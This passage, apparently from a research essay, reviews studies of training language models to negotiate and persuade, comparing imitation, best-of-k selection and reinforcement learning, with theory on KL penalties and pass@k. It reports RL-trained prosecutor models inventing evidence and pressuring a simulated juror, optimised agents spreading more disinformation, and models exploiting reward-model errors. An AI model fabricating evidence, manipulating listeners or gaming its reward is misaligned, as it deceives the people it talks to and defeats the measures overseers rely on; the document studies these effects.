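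Bergemann and colleagues then trained two smaller models, and RL had the opposite of its 2017 effect. Supervised fine-tuning on model-written negotiations roughly doubled the share of the gain that the two models captured, but made them lose more deals. RL against a fixed opponent recovered the lost deals but reduced the share of the gain. The researchers attribute this to the reward, which didn't distinguish a sensible refusal from a bad acceptance. Training on outcomes makes a negotiator tougher only if toughness earns a higher reward against the opponent used in training.

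*Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (Tabacof and Joglekar, 2026) trained models to act as sellers bargaining over contracts with 7 to 10 terms. A seller's score was its share of the best possible contract, from 0 to 1, or −0.3 if there was no deal. With the same training settings, reinforcement learning raised the score by only 0.001 for the smallest of four models but by 0.078 for the largest. A higher learning rate, which makes each training update larger, gave the second-smallest model a gain of 0.089.

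The two larger models also learned to name at least one term in their first message. With the higher learning rate, the largest did so in 99.7% of negotiations, up from 26.0% before training. If the buyer had accepted these opening terms, the seller would have scored 0.757 on average, 0.135 more than it did in the final deals. The gain again looks like the result of better offers, although Tabacof and Joglekar say they can't tell whether the openings caused it. The model with the largest gain named terms at the start in only 20.7% of negotiations.

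Some of the improvement created value for both sides, for instance when each party conceded terms it cared less about. But at the lower learning rate, about nine-tenths of the two larger sellers' gains came out of the buyer's share.

Tabacof and Joglekar also trained the smallest model with too high a learning rate, ten times the original, and some of the problems from 2017 returned. All the buyers in training had been GPT models, and the seller improved mostly against the test buyer from that family and much less against Claude. More than half of the seller's messages began with "I appreciate", and nine in ten contained fragments of the code it used to submit offers.

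In all three studies the trained agents bargained with other models, which leaves a serious gap in the evidence on how well they would do against people. Even a change of model can matter. The buyer that Liu, Chen and colleagues trained closed 92% of its deals with the familiar seller but 75% with GPT-5.4, although it still earned more than twice as much as GPT-5.4 did as a buyer against the same seller. In 2017, switching from a simulated partner to people lowered the rate of agreement by even more.

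## Models optimised to change people's minds

Outcome training mostly taught the negotiating agents to make better offers. A model that tries to change someone's opinion has no offers to improve, so any gain from training must come from what it writes. The largest tests of such training on people are the three experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues ran between December 2024 and May 2025. The 42,357 people who took part (76,977 counting repeat participation) discussed 707 political issues with 19 models, for about 9 minutes on average. No human persuaders took part, so the experiments can show what makes a model more persuasive but not whether it is more persuasive than people.

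### Copying the best dialogues or choosing by results

The second experiment compared imitation with outcome training directly. Hackenburg and colleagues trained two open models from Meta, Llama 3.1 8B and the roughly fifty times larger Llama 3.1 405B, to hold ordinary conversations. They tested four versions of each. The first had no training in persuasion. The second was trained to imitate about 9,000 persuasive dialogues chosen from the first experiment. The third used best-of-k selection, in which a reward model chose among at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. The fourth combined the two methods by having the reward model choose among replies from the model trained to imitate.

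Without training in persuasion, the models had an average effect of 7.3 points. Selection added 2.32 points. Copying added 0.26, which could easily be chance, since the published p-value of 0.23 implies a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 0.7. Combining the methods brought no clear extra benefit. Hackenburg and colleagues report that selection raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger model.

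The copying changed how the models argued, raising the share of their claims that were accurate by 4.89 percentage points, but it didn't make them more persuasive. One likely reason is that a single conversation is weak evidence of how good its arguments were. Suppose the persuasive quality of conversations has a standard deviation of 3 points, and differences between listeners add variation with a standard deviation of 20 points. In the sixth of conversations where opinions moved furthest, the shift would be about 30 points above average. But if the model repeated the same arguments to new listeners, they would be only about 0.7 points more persuasive than average, because most of the conversations selected as best would have had an unusually persuadable listener. Deltas on Change My View have the same weakness.

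The reward model could make better use of such noisy evidence because it had learned from unsuccessful conversations too, and could pick up how they differed from successful ones. It also compares candidate replies to the same listener at the same point in the conversation. A stubborn listener makes all 12 candidates less effective but doesn't change which is best.

Unlike RL, selection can only send replies that the model could have written without the reward model. This matters for the imitation limit because it means the gain of 2.32 points measures persuasive ability that the models already had but didn't show by default. Hackenburg and colleagues think their method probably understates what selection can do, because the reward model only chose among replies written under the same prompt, and replies written under different prompts would have varied more.

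Selection helped much less with models that had already been through a commercial developer's post-training. For GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, it made no difference in the second experiment (−0.08 points). In the third, which used 20 candidates and included Grok-3, it added 0.80 points. The weighted average is 0.63 points, on top of an effect of 9.8. The researchers suggest that these models write more consistent replies, so picking the best one gains less. Alternatively, the developers' training may already have made the more persuasive replies common.

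Extra facts seem to explain only a small part of the gain from selection, even though claim density explains much of the difference between AI and expert persuaders. Selection added only 1.15 checkable claims per conversation for the Llama models. When the researchers compared prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points of persuasion. At that rate, the extra claims would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points. The rest may have come from choosing facts that suited the listener or explaining them better, which would be closer to skill per word. This estimate is rough, because a claim may be worth more in a conversation that contains few of them.

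### Size, developers' training and prompts

The same experiments measured several other ways to make a model more persuasive.

| Change | Gain in persuasive effect | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the most persuasive dialogues | 0.26 points (not significant) | 4.89 points more claims accurate |
| Selection by reward model, Llama models | 2.32 points | 2.22 points fewer claims accurate |
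| Selection by reward model, commercial models | 0.63 points | – |
| Ten times as much computing in pretraining | 1.59 points | Higher among models with the same post-training |
| Newer version of GPT-4o | 3.50 points | 12.53 points fewer claims accurate |
| Prompt to persuade with information | 2.29 points | 10 to 16 points fewer claims accurate in the two most persuasive models |
| Information about the listener | 0.43 points | – |

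The estimate for computing comes from 17 models without special training in persuasion. The largest used tens of thousands of times as much computing in pretraining as the smallest. Across all 17, each tenfold increase in computing was associated with a gain of 1.59 points (interval 1.07 to 2.13). The gain was 1.83 points among models that the researchers had given the same conversational training. It was only 0.32 points (interval −1.18 to 1.85) among models post-trained by their developers, because differences in post-training obscured any effect of size.

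GPT-4o is the most striking example. Its August 2024 version had an effect of 8.62 points, and its March 2025 version 11.76. In a direct comparison, the newer version was 3.50 points more persuasive, slightly more than the 3.19 points that the researchers' trend predicts from a hundredfold increase in computing. The newer version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which are probably much larger. Hackenburg and colleagues treat the two versions of GPT-4o as equally large and attribute the difference to post-training.

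This counts against the claim that post-training changes a model's manner more than its skill, though how strongly depends on the definition of skill. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how it trained either version, so the gain may have come from imitation, RL or a general preference for fuller answers. Part of the gain was a greater tendency to produce facts. When prompted to persuade with information, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts.

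The information prompt told the model to lead with evidence that the listener was unlikely to know. It had an effect of 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a basic prompt that only said to be as persuasive as possible. The next best of the eight prompts beat the basic prompt by 1.37 points. Two strategies from research on human canvassing did worse than the basic prompt: appealing to the listener's moral values, and drawing out the listener's views before arguing. They may work better for human canvassers, whose sympathy seems more genuine.

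A few sentences of instruction thus helped about as much as choosing the best of 12 replies at every turn. But writing such a prompt requires knowing in advance which way of arguing works best, while outcome training doesn't.

The researchers gave models information about listeners in the prompt, in the dialogues that the models copied, and in the data for the reward model. This information could include age, party, initial opinion and the listener's own explanation of that opinion. On average, it added 0.43 points (interval 0.22 to 0.64), and none of the three methods added more than 1 point. Tailoring helps only to the extent that different arguments work on different people, so the small gain suggests that most listeners found much the same arguments persuasive.

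Conversation increased persuasion more than tailoring did. A single 200-word message from GPT-4o had a persuasive effect of 6.1 points, and a conversation with it had an effect 2.94 points larger. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

### Using everything at once

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how persuasive a model would be if someone combined the most effective methods. They used a statistical model to predict the persuasive effect of every combination of language model, prompt, training and personal information. To avoid rewarding lucky results, they made each prediction without using the conversations being predicted. The 500 conversations with the highest predictions had an average effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 across all conversations. Among listeners who had initially disagreed with the statement, the average effect was 26.1 points,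 compared with 15.2 across all such listeners.

The best combinations of early 2025 achieved 15.9 points, but none of them included RL aimed at persuasion, so this figure is not an upper limit. It also can't be compared directly with the effects in the 2026 contests, which used different issues and listeners.

The most persuasive conversations were also less accurate. They averaged 22.5 checkable claims, compared with 5.6 overall, and a fact-checking model rated 30.0% of those claims inaccurate, compared with 16.0% overall. Professional fact-checkers gave similar ratings on a sample. Larger models weren't always more reliable. In one experiment, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about 13 percentage points more than for the much older GPT-3.5.

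The false claims may have been a by-product of producing so many claims, rather than the reason these models were persuasive. Across the experiments, conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. They also told one model to make up evidence whenever a lie would persuade better than the truth. It was 0.73 points less persuasive than with the ordinary information prompt, a difference that could be due to chance. Anthropic's 2024 study had found that permission to invent facts made its model more persuasive. The newer test is only weak evidence against this, because the model already made many inaccurate claims without the instruction to deceive, which raised their share by only 2.51 percentage points.

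### Reinforcement learning on clicks

Examples of RL that changes a model's weights using real people's reactions come from advertising. Researchers had used RL to optimise advertising text for years, according to *Natural Language Generation for Advertising* (2023), a survey of the field. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues ran the largest live test at Meta, described in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They worked on a tool that suggests new versions of an advertiser's text. Given "Spend your weekend with a new book! Come visit the bookstore today", for instance, it offers several alternatives, and the advertiser decides which to use.

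The imitation model was a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 trained to imitate examples of rewritten ads. A larger model wrote some of the examples and contractors wrote others, following instructions such as "paraphrase and shorten". This training did not depend on whether an ad had worked.

Jiang and colleagues then trained the same model further with RL. Advertisers on Facebook often try several texts with the same picture, title and audience, so the company had many pairs of ads that differed only in wording. The researchers trained a reward model on these pairs, counting the text with the higher click-through rate (the share of views that lead to a click) as the better one, and used its scores for RL. They also penalised the model for drifting too far from a reference model and for length, because its ads otherwise tended to be too long.

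In a ten-week trial in early 2024, 34,849 American advertisers were randomly assigned either the imitation model or the RL model. Advertisers with the RL model had a 6.7% higher click-through rate, a rise from about 3.1% to 3.3%, or two extra clicks per 1,000 views. The p-value was 0.03, and the published standard error implies a confidence interval from about 0.7% to 13%. The RL model probably did better, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

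Some of that advantage may have come from the number of text variations rather than better wording. Advertisers with the RL model used 18.5% more variations, although they created about the same number of ads. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions more. More variations could also improve an ad's results, because Facebook's delivery system favours the ones that perform best and can find a better one when it has more to choose from. The experiment measures the overall benefit of giving advertisers the RL model, which includes this effect.

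Clicks are also a weak measure of persuasion. People may click on a bookshop's ad because they already wanted a book, or click out of curiosity and buy nothing. Jiang and colleagues treat clicks as a substitute for purchases, which are too rare to give a clear signal. Suppose a plain ad gets 30 clicks and 3 sales per 1,000 views, while a teasing one gets 40 clicks and 2 sales. Training on clicks would favour the teasing ad, even though it sells fewer books.

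Despite these problems, the test is valuable because both models started from the same Llama 2, and the main difference was training on results. It supports the view that RL can add something that copying examples doesn't. It doesn't show that the RL model writes better ads than a good copywriter, because nobody compared the two. The training also couldn't reward much invention, because the reward model had learned from a fixed set of past ads and the researchers didn't feed the results of the new ones back into training. They suggest that doing so repeatedly could let a model discover formats that weren't in the historical data.

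### Reinforcement learning on simulated listeners

Using a model as the listener during training is much cheaper than recruiting people. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) used records of criminal trials at the Old Bailey in London between 1674 and 1913. A small language model, playing the prosecutor, received a fixed list of evidence and had three messages to convince a juror, played by a larger model. After each message, the juror gave a probability of voting to convict. The reward was the final probability minus the initial one, plus a small bonus for using the right format.

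The researchers trained two prosecutors, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and tested them on 100 other cases. When the juror was stubborn and started at 0.10, the prosecutors raised the juror's probability of guilt by an average of 0.49 and 0.37 before RL. Afterwards, both raised it by 0.86, close to the maximum possible 0.90. By comparison, the most persuasive conversations of 2025 raised agreement with a policy by 26.1 points out of 100 among people who had initially disagreed. Agreement with a policy isn't the same as belief in someone's guilt, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the simulated juror was unusually easy to persuade.

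The trained prosecutors also invented evidence. They made about one unsupported claim per case before RL and more than six afterwards. In an 1804 murder case that arose from rumours of a ghost in Hammersmith, one prosecutor asserted, with no support in the evidence, that nobody had reported seeing a phantom on the night of the killing. The models also learned to press the juror with phrases such as "I urge you to update your belief", which suit a juror that has to report a number after every message but might seem strange to a human one.

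Wei and colleagues checked which tactics were associated with larger shifts in the juror's belief. Misrepresenting evidence, inventing it and pressuring the juror were among the most successful, but so were some honest tactics, such as logical argument. The reward did not distinguish between honest and dishonest tactics. The simulated juror may again respond differently from people, since an instruction to invent evidence did not clearly increase persuasion among the human listeners in 2025.

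Some of the models' fabrications were not deliberate lies. When the researchers asked the models whether fabricated claims were true, the models accepted more of them as RL progressed. However, teaching the models to recognise fabrications almost perfectly did little to reduce their use of dishonest or coercive tactics. Subtracting 0.3 from the reward for each such tactic more than halved the number of tactics, but training then increased the prosecutors' persuasiveness far less.

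The experiment also suggests that a model can lose what it learned by imitation once training rewards something else. Before RL, the researchers fine-tuned some models on 614 dialogues that contained no dishonest or coercive tactics. These models used fewer such tactics at first, but RL on the juror's belief soon undid much of the improvement.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, report similar side effects, with much smaller gains, in simulated markets, elections and social media. Optimising models to win over a simulated audience increased sales by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. In the elections, vote share rose by 4.9% and disinformation by 22.3%. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%. These side effects appeared even though the models were instructed to stay truthful.

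Models can learn more than dishonesty from simulated listeners. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave each simulated listener a hidden reason to resist, such as a firm belief or a dislike of being pushed. The persuader, a model with 4 billion parameters, had to discover that reason through conversation. Its reward depended on whether the listener accepted and how another model rated its strategy.

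The researchers added a reward for progress at each turn. After each exchange they asked the listener model three private questions, one of which was whether it felt more open to the proposal than before. For each question, they subtracted the probability of "no" from the probability of "yes" and averaged the results. If $B_t$ is that average after turn t, the reward for the turn was

$$r_t = \frac{B_t - B_{t-1}}{2}$$

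A message that moved the average from −0.6 to 0.2 would earn 0.4, even if the listener hadn't agreed to anything yet. This makes learning easier because the persuader gets feedback on each message rather than only on whether the whole conversation succeeded. Researchers can't directly observe a person's private reactions, but they could ask people to rate their opinion after every message.

In 120 new scenarios, the trained model obtained full agreement in 52.5% of conversations, compared with 35.8% for a version trained without the reward for progress and 25.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the best model that had only received a prompt. Each figure is uncertain by up to 9 percentage points. The trained model also did better than the prompted models against two listener models that it hadn't encountered before, so its advantage wasn't specific to one listener. Its success rate still varied by listener,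 from 45% with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 75% with GPT-5.6 Luna.

When the researchers doubled the weight of the reward for progress, the persuader learned to make listeners receptive without getting them to commit. Listeners ended up just as open to the proposal, but fewer of them, only 30.0%, agreed in full. A charity might have the same problem if it trained a fundraiser on how warmly people felt about the cause.

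The successful model usually asked about the listener's concerns first, then proposed a concrete plan and asked for a commitment. Nobody had told it to use this order, but any good salesperson would recognise the approach, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did something similar without the training. RL had made a small model better at using a familiar method, as it had with feigned interest in 2017.

Some training set-ups can't go beyond familiar methods even in principle. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (Zeng et al., 2026) describes a system in which the persuader chooses at each turn from 27 named strategies, such as appeals to logic or credibility. The persuader earns reward when a listener moves towards donating and loses reward if the listener changes their mind. Reinforcement learning can teach such a system when to use each strategy,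 but it can't teach a strategy that isn't on the list.

None of these gains on simulated listeners shows that a human would be easier to persuade. Liu, Shen and colleagues say it is an open question whether their results carry over to people.

### The missing experiment

A limited search in October 2026 found no study that used RL to train a language model's weights on changes in real people's opinions. Such work may exist, particularly inside companies, but without it the evidence has a gap on the most disputed part of the argument about imitation. The human experiments of 2025 used real opinions but only selected among a model's replies, without training its weights. Meta did train the weights, but it rewarded clicks rather than changes in opinion.

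Cost alone doesn't explain the gap. Liu, Shen and colleagues planned a full training run of 14,400 conversations, with four conversations per scenario in each of two passes through 1,800 scenarios. At the $20 an hour Barnes assumed, human listeners for that many ten-minute conversations would cost about $48,000. The 2025 experiments included more than 91,000 persuasive conversations.

Human reactions are much harder to learn from, however. Training can compare four approaches on the same simulated listener by restarting the conversation each time, but a real listener remembers the first attempt. Researchers would have to try each approach on different people and average out their individual differences. That takes hundreds of conversations per approach, and a model in training may try thousands of approaches.

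A reward model would make the problem more manageable. Hackenburg and colleagues used one, trained on real changes of opinion, to choose among finished replies. Researchers could also use such a model as the reward for RL, much as Meta did with clicks. They would then need to test the trained language model on new people, since it might have learned to score well on the reward model without persuading anyone. Training the reward model on those new conversations would correct some of its errors before the next round of RL.

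The most informative version would start from one model and compare copying, selection and RL with expert human persuaders on the same issues. It should train and test the models at about 50 words per message and a human typing speed. If the RL model still persuaded better than the experts, neither its speed nor the volume of its text could explain the difference.

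## How far outcome training can move a model from human text

No published study has tested RL on real changes of opinion, so estimates of what it could add have to come from mathematics and from tasks where RL is common. Researchers who study those tasks disagree about whether outcome training creates skill or only selects the best of what the model learned by imitation.

### The penalty for drifting

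Developers seldom let RL pursue the score alone. They usually subtract a penalty that grows as the model moves away from the version it started as. If $q_0$ is the starting model and $q$ the trained one, training raises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[r(x, y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, q_0)$$

where β sets the strength of the penalty. In pretraining, the KL divergence measured the distance from human text. Here it measures the distance from a model that learned from human text, so the penalty ties the trained model to that text only indirectly.

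This problem has an exact solution, which Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, use as their starting point:

$$q^*(y \mid x) \propto q_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Training multiplies each reply's old probability by a factor that depends on its score. In the fundraising letters, 10% open with the price of a vaccine and raise 2 units of money, while the other 90% open with one child and raise 1. With a penalty strength of β = 1, the vaccine opening's share rises from 10% to 23%. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.25, it rises to 86%.

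If a model gives an opening zero probability before outcome training, the training leaves it at zero, however much money the opening would raise. Language models give almost any text some probability, so the practical question is whether a good reply is likely enough for the model to produce it during training.

Developers use the penalty mainly to help preserve the model's other abilities and to keep its replies similar to those the reward model learned from, where the reward model's predictions are most reliable. They can weaken or remove the penalty, so it is not a fixed limit on what RL can do.

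### What the best of k replies can gain

Best-of-k selection also moves a system away from its starting model, by an amount that is easy to calculate. Rank all the replies the model might write from worst (0) to best (1). A single reply is equally likely to fall anywhere in this ranking, while the best of k replies falls at rank u with density $k u^{k-1}$, which favours the top. The KL divergence between the two is

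$$\int_0^1 k u^{k-1} \ln\!\left(k u^{k-1}\right) du = \ln k - \frac{k-1}{k}$$

For k = 12, this comes to 1.57 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. On a geometric average, selection makes the replies that are sent about 4.8 times as probable.

Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula, which researchers had often treated as exact, is only an upper bound. For example, if a model can write only two replies, each half the time, selection can at most make the better one certain, so the divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, however large k is. The formula is nearly exact for long replies, which a model rarely writes twice.

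How far a model moves from its starting model also limits its average gain in score. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, showed that the gain is at most σ√(2·KL) if the starting model's scores are sub-Gaussian, meaning roughly that extreme scores are no more common than under a bell curve with spread σ. No algorithm can beat this bound, whether it uses RL or selection. The table compares the bound with the expected gain from selection when scores follow a bell curve exactly. The last column assumes a spread of 3 points in persuasive effect, as in the earlier invented example.

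| Candidates | KL divergence, at most | Upper bound on the gain | Expected gain | Gain if σ = 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.57 nats | 1.77σ | 1.63σ | 4.9 points |
| 20 | 2.05 nats | 2.02σ | 1.87σ | 5.6 points |
| 1,000 | 5.91 nats | 3.44σ | 3.24σ | 9.7 points |

Going from 12 candidates to 1,000 only doubles the gain. If a few rare replies scored far above the rest, the scores would have a fatter upper tail than a bell curve, and larger gains would be possible at the same distance.

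Even the modest gain from choosing among 12 candidates could be enough to exceed the best-human limit. In the toy example, imitation could not exceed 12 points because that was the strong persuaders' average. But their messages vary in persuasiveness, so if a model imitates them perfectly and a reward model picks the best of 12 messages each time, the average rises to 16.9 points. A strong persuader might have written any of the selected messages, but would not write that well every time.

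These figures assume that the reward model ranks replies correctly. If its scores have a correlation of ρ with the true effects, and both follow bell curves, the true gain is only ρ times as large. With a correlation of 0.5, choosing the best of 12 candidates gains 2.4 points instead of 4.9, and gaining 4.9 takes slightly more than 1,000 candidates. Improving the reward model can therefore increase the gain far more than adding candidates.

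Mroueh also considers the worst case. If a reward model is never wrong by more than 1 point about any reply, the true gain from picking the best of 12 replies can fall short of the predicted gain by at most about 1.5 points. With any number of replies, the shortfall is at most 2 points. Real reward models may be badly wrong about unusual replies, so these limits aren't guaranteed to hold for them.

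### Moving the starting point

The bound limits how far a model can improve at a given distance from a particular starting model, but a developer can retrain the model to write the winning replies itself and then select again. According to Beirami and colleagues, Meta trained Llama 2 partly on replies that won best-of-k selection.

If the retrained model reproduced the winning replies in exactly the right proportions, a second round with 12 candidates would be equivalent to choosing the best of 144 replies from the original model, and the expected gain would rise from 1.63σ to 2.63σ. Five rounds would be equivalent to choosing the best of 248,832, a gain of about 4.6σ, and the final model would write replies of that quality without any selection. But every reply would still be one the original model could have written. To go further, the retrained model would have to generalise from the winners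 and write good replies that the original would practically never have written.

Gains from selection also add up over the turns of a conversation. Suppose a conversation has six turns that contribute equally and independently to the listener's final opinion, and whole conversations again have a spread of 3 points. Picking the best of 12 finished conversations gains 4.9 points. Picking the best of 12 replies at every turn gains about 2 points per turn, or 12 in total, with a KL divergence of up to 9.4 nats. Hackenburg and colleagues measured a far smaller gain of 2.32 points for Llama models. Their reward model was imperfect, and real turns are not independent, since a listener who has accepted one good argument may have less to learn from the next.

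### Whether RL adds ability or concentrates it

Research on mathematics and programming has directly tested whether RL extends the range of problems a model can solve. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. RL should raise pass@1 even if it only makes existing solutions more frequent, but it should raise pass@k at large k only if it creates new ability.

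Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models' performance on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning before and after reinforcement learning (RL). The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models often overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of training problems, RL raised the share solved in one attempt (pass@1) from 26.1% to 42.5%, but lowered the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256).

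A made-up example shows how both can happen. A base model solves half of its problems 10% of the time and the other half 1% of the time. RL raises the first group to 90% but lowers the second to zero.

| | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.5% | 96% |
| After RL | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is far more useful, but it has lost its rare solutions. RL could similarly make a model less persuasive by removing an unusual argument that worked only on a small minority of listeners.

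The base models don't seem to have succeeded through lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to 25 problems that the base model rarely solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. The base model also gave high probabilities to the RL-trained model's solutions, which suggests that it could have written them itself. Adding a mild KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but greatly lowered pass@128, so tying a model to its starting point doesn't necessarily preserve the variety of its replies. Training on a stronger model's solutions did increase the number of problems a model could solve.

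Critics replied that the experiments had used familiar kinds of problems and stopped training too early. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes this as the argument of ProRL, a project that trained for longer. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that a 4-billion-parameter model solved none of a family of programming puzzles in 128 attempts each, but solved all of them after RL in several stages.

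The clearest evidence about how this can happen comes from *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026). The researchers trained a small model from scratch on an invented system of rules for rewriting strings of letters, so they knew exactly what it had seen. One rule might allow "dff" to become "b". The task was to shrink a long string to a single letter. The researchers made the harder puzzles too long to solve one rule at a time within the model's word limit, so the model had to find shortcuts that combined several rules in one step.

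At the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved no puzzles in 1,024 attempts per puzzle. After RL that rewarded only a correct final letter, the model solved such puzzles within 16 attempts. During training, it first became more reliable at single steps, then began to combine them into shortcuts, and later reused those shortcuts on new puzzles.

Abdulsalam and colleagues also trained a version to copy its own successful solutions. It improved faster at first but soon stopped improving. A successful solution can contain invalid steps that did no harm, and copying teaches those steps too. RL also uses failed attempts, so it discourages steps that are more common in them. The same difference may help explain why copying persuasive dialogues added so little in 2025, since a conversation that changed someone's mind may contain many sentences that did nothing to persuade them.

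RL's shortcuts appeared reliably only if the pretraining data contained runs of consecutive shortening steps. A model that had seen about as many shortening steps, but fewer in a row, did much worse. In a second experiment, Abdulsalam and colleagues used Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, to simplify logical circuits. After RL, the model solved 57 of 160 circuits that were too long for single steps, with 16 attempts per circuit. The starting model rarely solved any such circuit in 1,024 attempts.

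RL still needs an occasional success to learn from. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, note that a common form of RL compares several attempts at the same problem. If all of them fail, they get the same score and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has less than a 1% chance of succeeding at least once in a group of eight. In the paper's experiments, ordinary RL lowered average pass@256 (the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts) by 0.5 percentage points. Choosing problems of suitable difficulty and adding a few worked solutions from a teacher to each round raised it 9.8 points above the base models. Part of that gain came from the teacher, so it doesn't show what RL can do alone.

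The order of training may also matter. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that RL applied directly to a partly pretrained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on school mathematics, whereas RL after supervised fine-tuning only made the model more reliable at what it could already do. *KARL* (2026) describes an agent for multi-step knowledge tasks. After three rounds of RL, the agent did better with two attempts than its starting model did with 16. Sixteen attempts are too few to rule out that RL only made existing abilities more reliable, although the agent also solved some tasks that its predecessor had not.

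Pass@k is an imperfect test for either side. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) treats it as one practical measure of what a base model can do, because a solution may be within the model's range but too rare to appear in any feasible number of attempts. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) adds that a higher pass@k doesn't prove that a model has kept all its earlier abilities. The evidence best fits the survey's middle position, that RL mostly concentrates ability on problems the base model already solves and may create new ability on those it can almost solve.

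### What carries over to persuasion

Even if Yue and colleagues are right that RL keeps a model within the range of its base model, that range may differ from a human's. A base model might write an exceptionally persuasive reply once in 256 attempts. RL could make such replies routine without adding any new ability, while a person in a live conversation can't draft 256 replies and send the best one.

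However, researchers can't measure pass@k for persuasion in the same way, because the same message may persuade one listener and annoy another, whereas a proof's correctness doesn't depend on who reads it. Comparing 256 messages would therefore take 256 separate groups of listeners.

Persuasion can give RL finer-grained feedback than mathematics does. A wrong answer to a mathematics problem usually earns no reward, even if it was close, but a listener who moves from 20 to 25 on the agreement scale provides useful feedback even though they still disagree. A model can therefore improve gradually without first achieving a complete success, so the problem that Cai and colleagues identified should be less severe for persuasion.

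The shortcuts in the letter puzzles suggest how RL could build new persuasive methods out of old ones. A model might already be able to ask about a concern, concede a point and cite a statistic, but seldom do all three in the most effective order. RL could train it to do so reliably. Whether that sequence counts as a new tactic is partly a matter of definition, but either way the model could become more persuasive than its base model. The larger obstacle is that persuasion doesn't provide perfect feedback after every attempt, as the puzzles did.

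### The price of feedback

Barnes argued in 2021 that persuasion is well suited to machine learning because conversations are short and feedback is plentiful. Developers can start from good human examples and ask listeners for their attitudes right away. Even if the reward came several days later, Barnes expected persuasion to be much easier to learn than carrying out plans over months or years.

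The comparison with long-term planning is fair, but mathematics and programming are harder for persuasion training to match. A computer can check thousands of mathematical or programming answers cheaply and consistently. A person takes several minutes to respond, wants to be paid, and may change their answer for reasons unrelated to the message.

It is possible to estimate how much this noise matters. Suppose researchers want to know whether a new version of a model is more persuasive than the old one, and give each version its own group of listeners. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of δ points at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

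$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2 s^2}{\delta^2}$$

conversations, where s is the standard deviation of listeners' answers. The table uses the earlier figure of 20 points for s, and Barnes's $20 an hour for ten-minute conversations.

| True gain | Conversations per group | Cost of both groups |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 250 | $1,700 |
| 2.32 points (as measured for selection with Llama models) | 1,170 | $7,800 |
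| 1 point | 6,280 | $42,000 |
| 0.26 points (as measured for copying) | 93,000 | $620,000 |

Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many conversations. If the scatter were 15 points instead of 20, detecting a one-point gain would take about 3,500 conversations per group.

Lasting persuasion is much harder to train for. In the 2026 contests, about six-sevenths of the AI's effect had disappeared after 5 to 10 months. If a one-point improvement faded at the same rate, about 0.14 points would remain, and detecting that would take about 300,000 conversations per group. Direct training on outcomes is therefore more likely to produce a model that changes people's answers at the end of a chat than one that changes their convictions.

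Training on people is still possible despite these figures. RL can learn from many noisy results without confirming that each small step was an improvement, and a reward model can combine evidence from all earlier conversations. The 30 million conversations in Barnes's $100 million budget would also cover about 2,400 separate tests for a one-point difference. A few large companies could afford that budget.

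Companies with popular products can collect some kinds of feedback almost for free. Meta learned from whether people clicked during normal use, and a shop can count purchases. Barnes's argument is strong for outcomes like these but weaker for opinions, because most people don't rate their political views before and after using a chatbot.

### Replies that exploit errors in the score

Reward models and simulated listeners make feedback easy to get, but a model can learn to exploit their mistakes. Suppose that one reply in 500 contains a phrase that a reward model rates far too highly, although it persuades nobody. If the reward model picks the best of 12 replies, its pick will contain the phrase 2.4% of the time. With 1,000 replies to pick from, that rises to 86%. RL could teach the model to write the phrase every time.

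A model can also drift gradually into territory where its reward model is unreliable. Mroueh analyses a case in which the reward model overestimates replies more as the trained model moves away from its starting point. In a simplified version, let the scores have a spread of 3 points, and let the overestimate grow by 1 point per nat. At a distance of d nats, the true gain is then at most

$$3\sqrt{2d} - d$$

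The true gain peaks at 4.5 points at 4.5 nats and falls back to zero at 18 nats, where the reward model could still predict a gain of 18 points. A developer who watched only the predicted score would keep training long after the model had started to get worse. Mroueh cites experiments by Gao and colleagues in which the true reward fell in this way while a reward model's scores rose. A KL penalty can stop the drift earlier, but choosing the right strength requires some measurements of the true effect.

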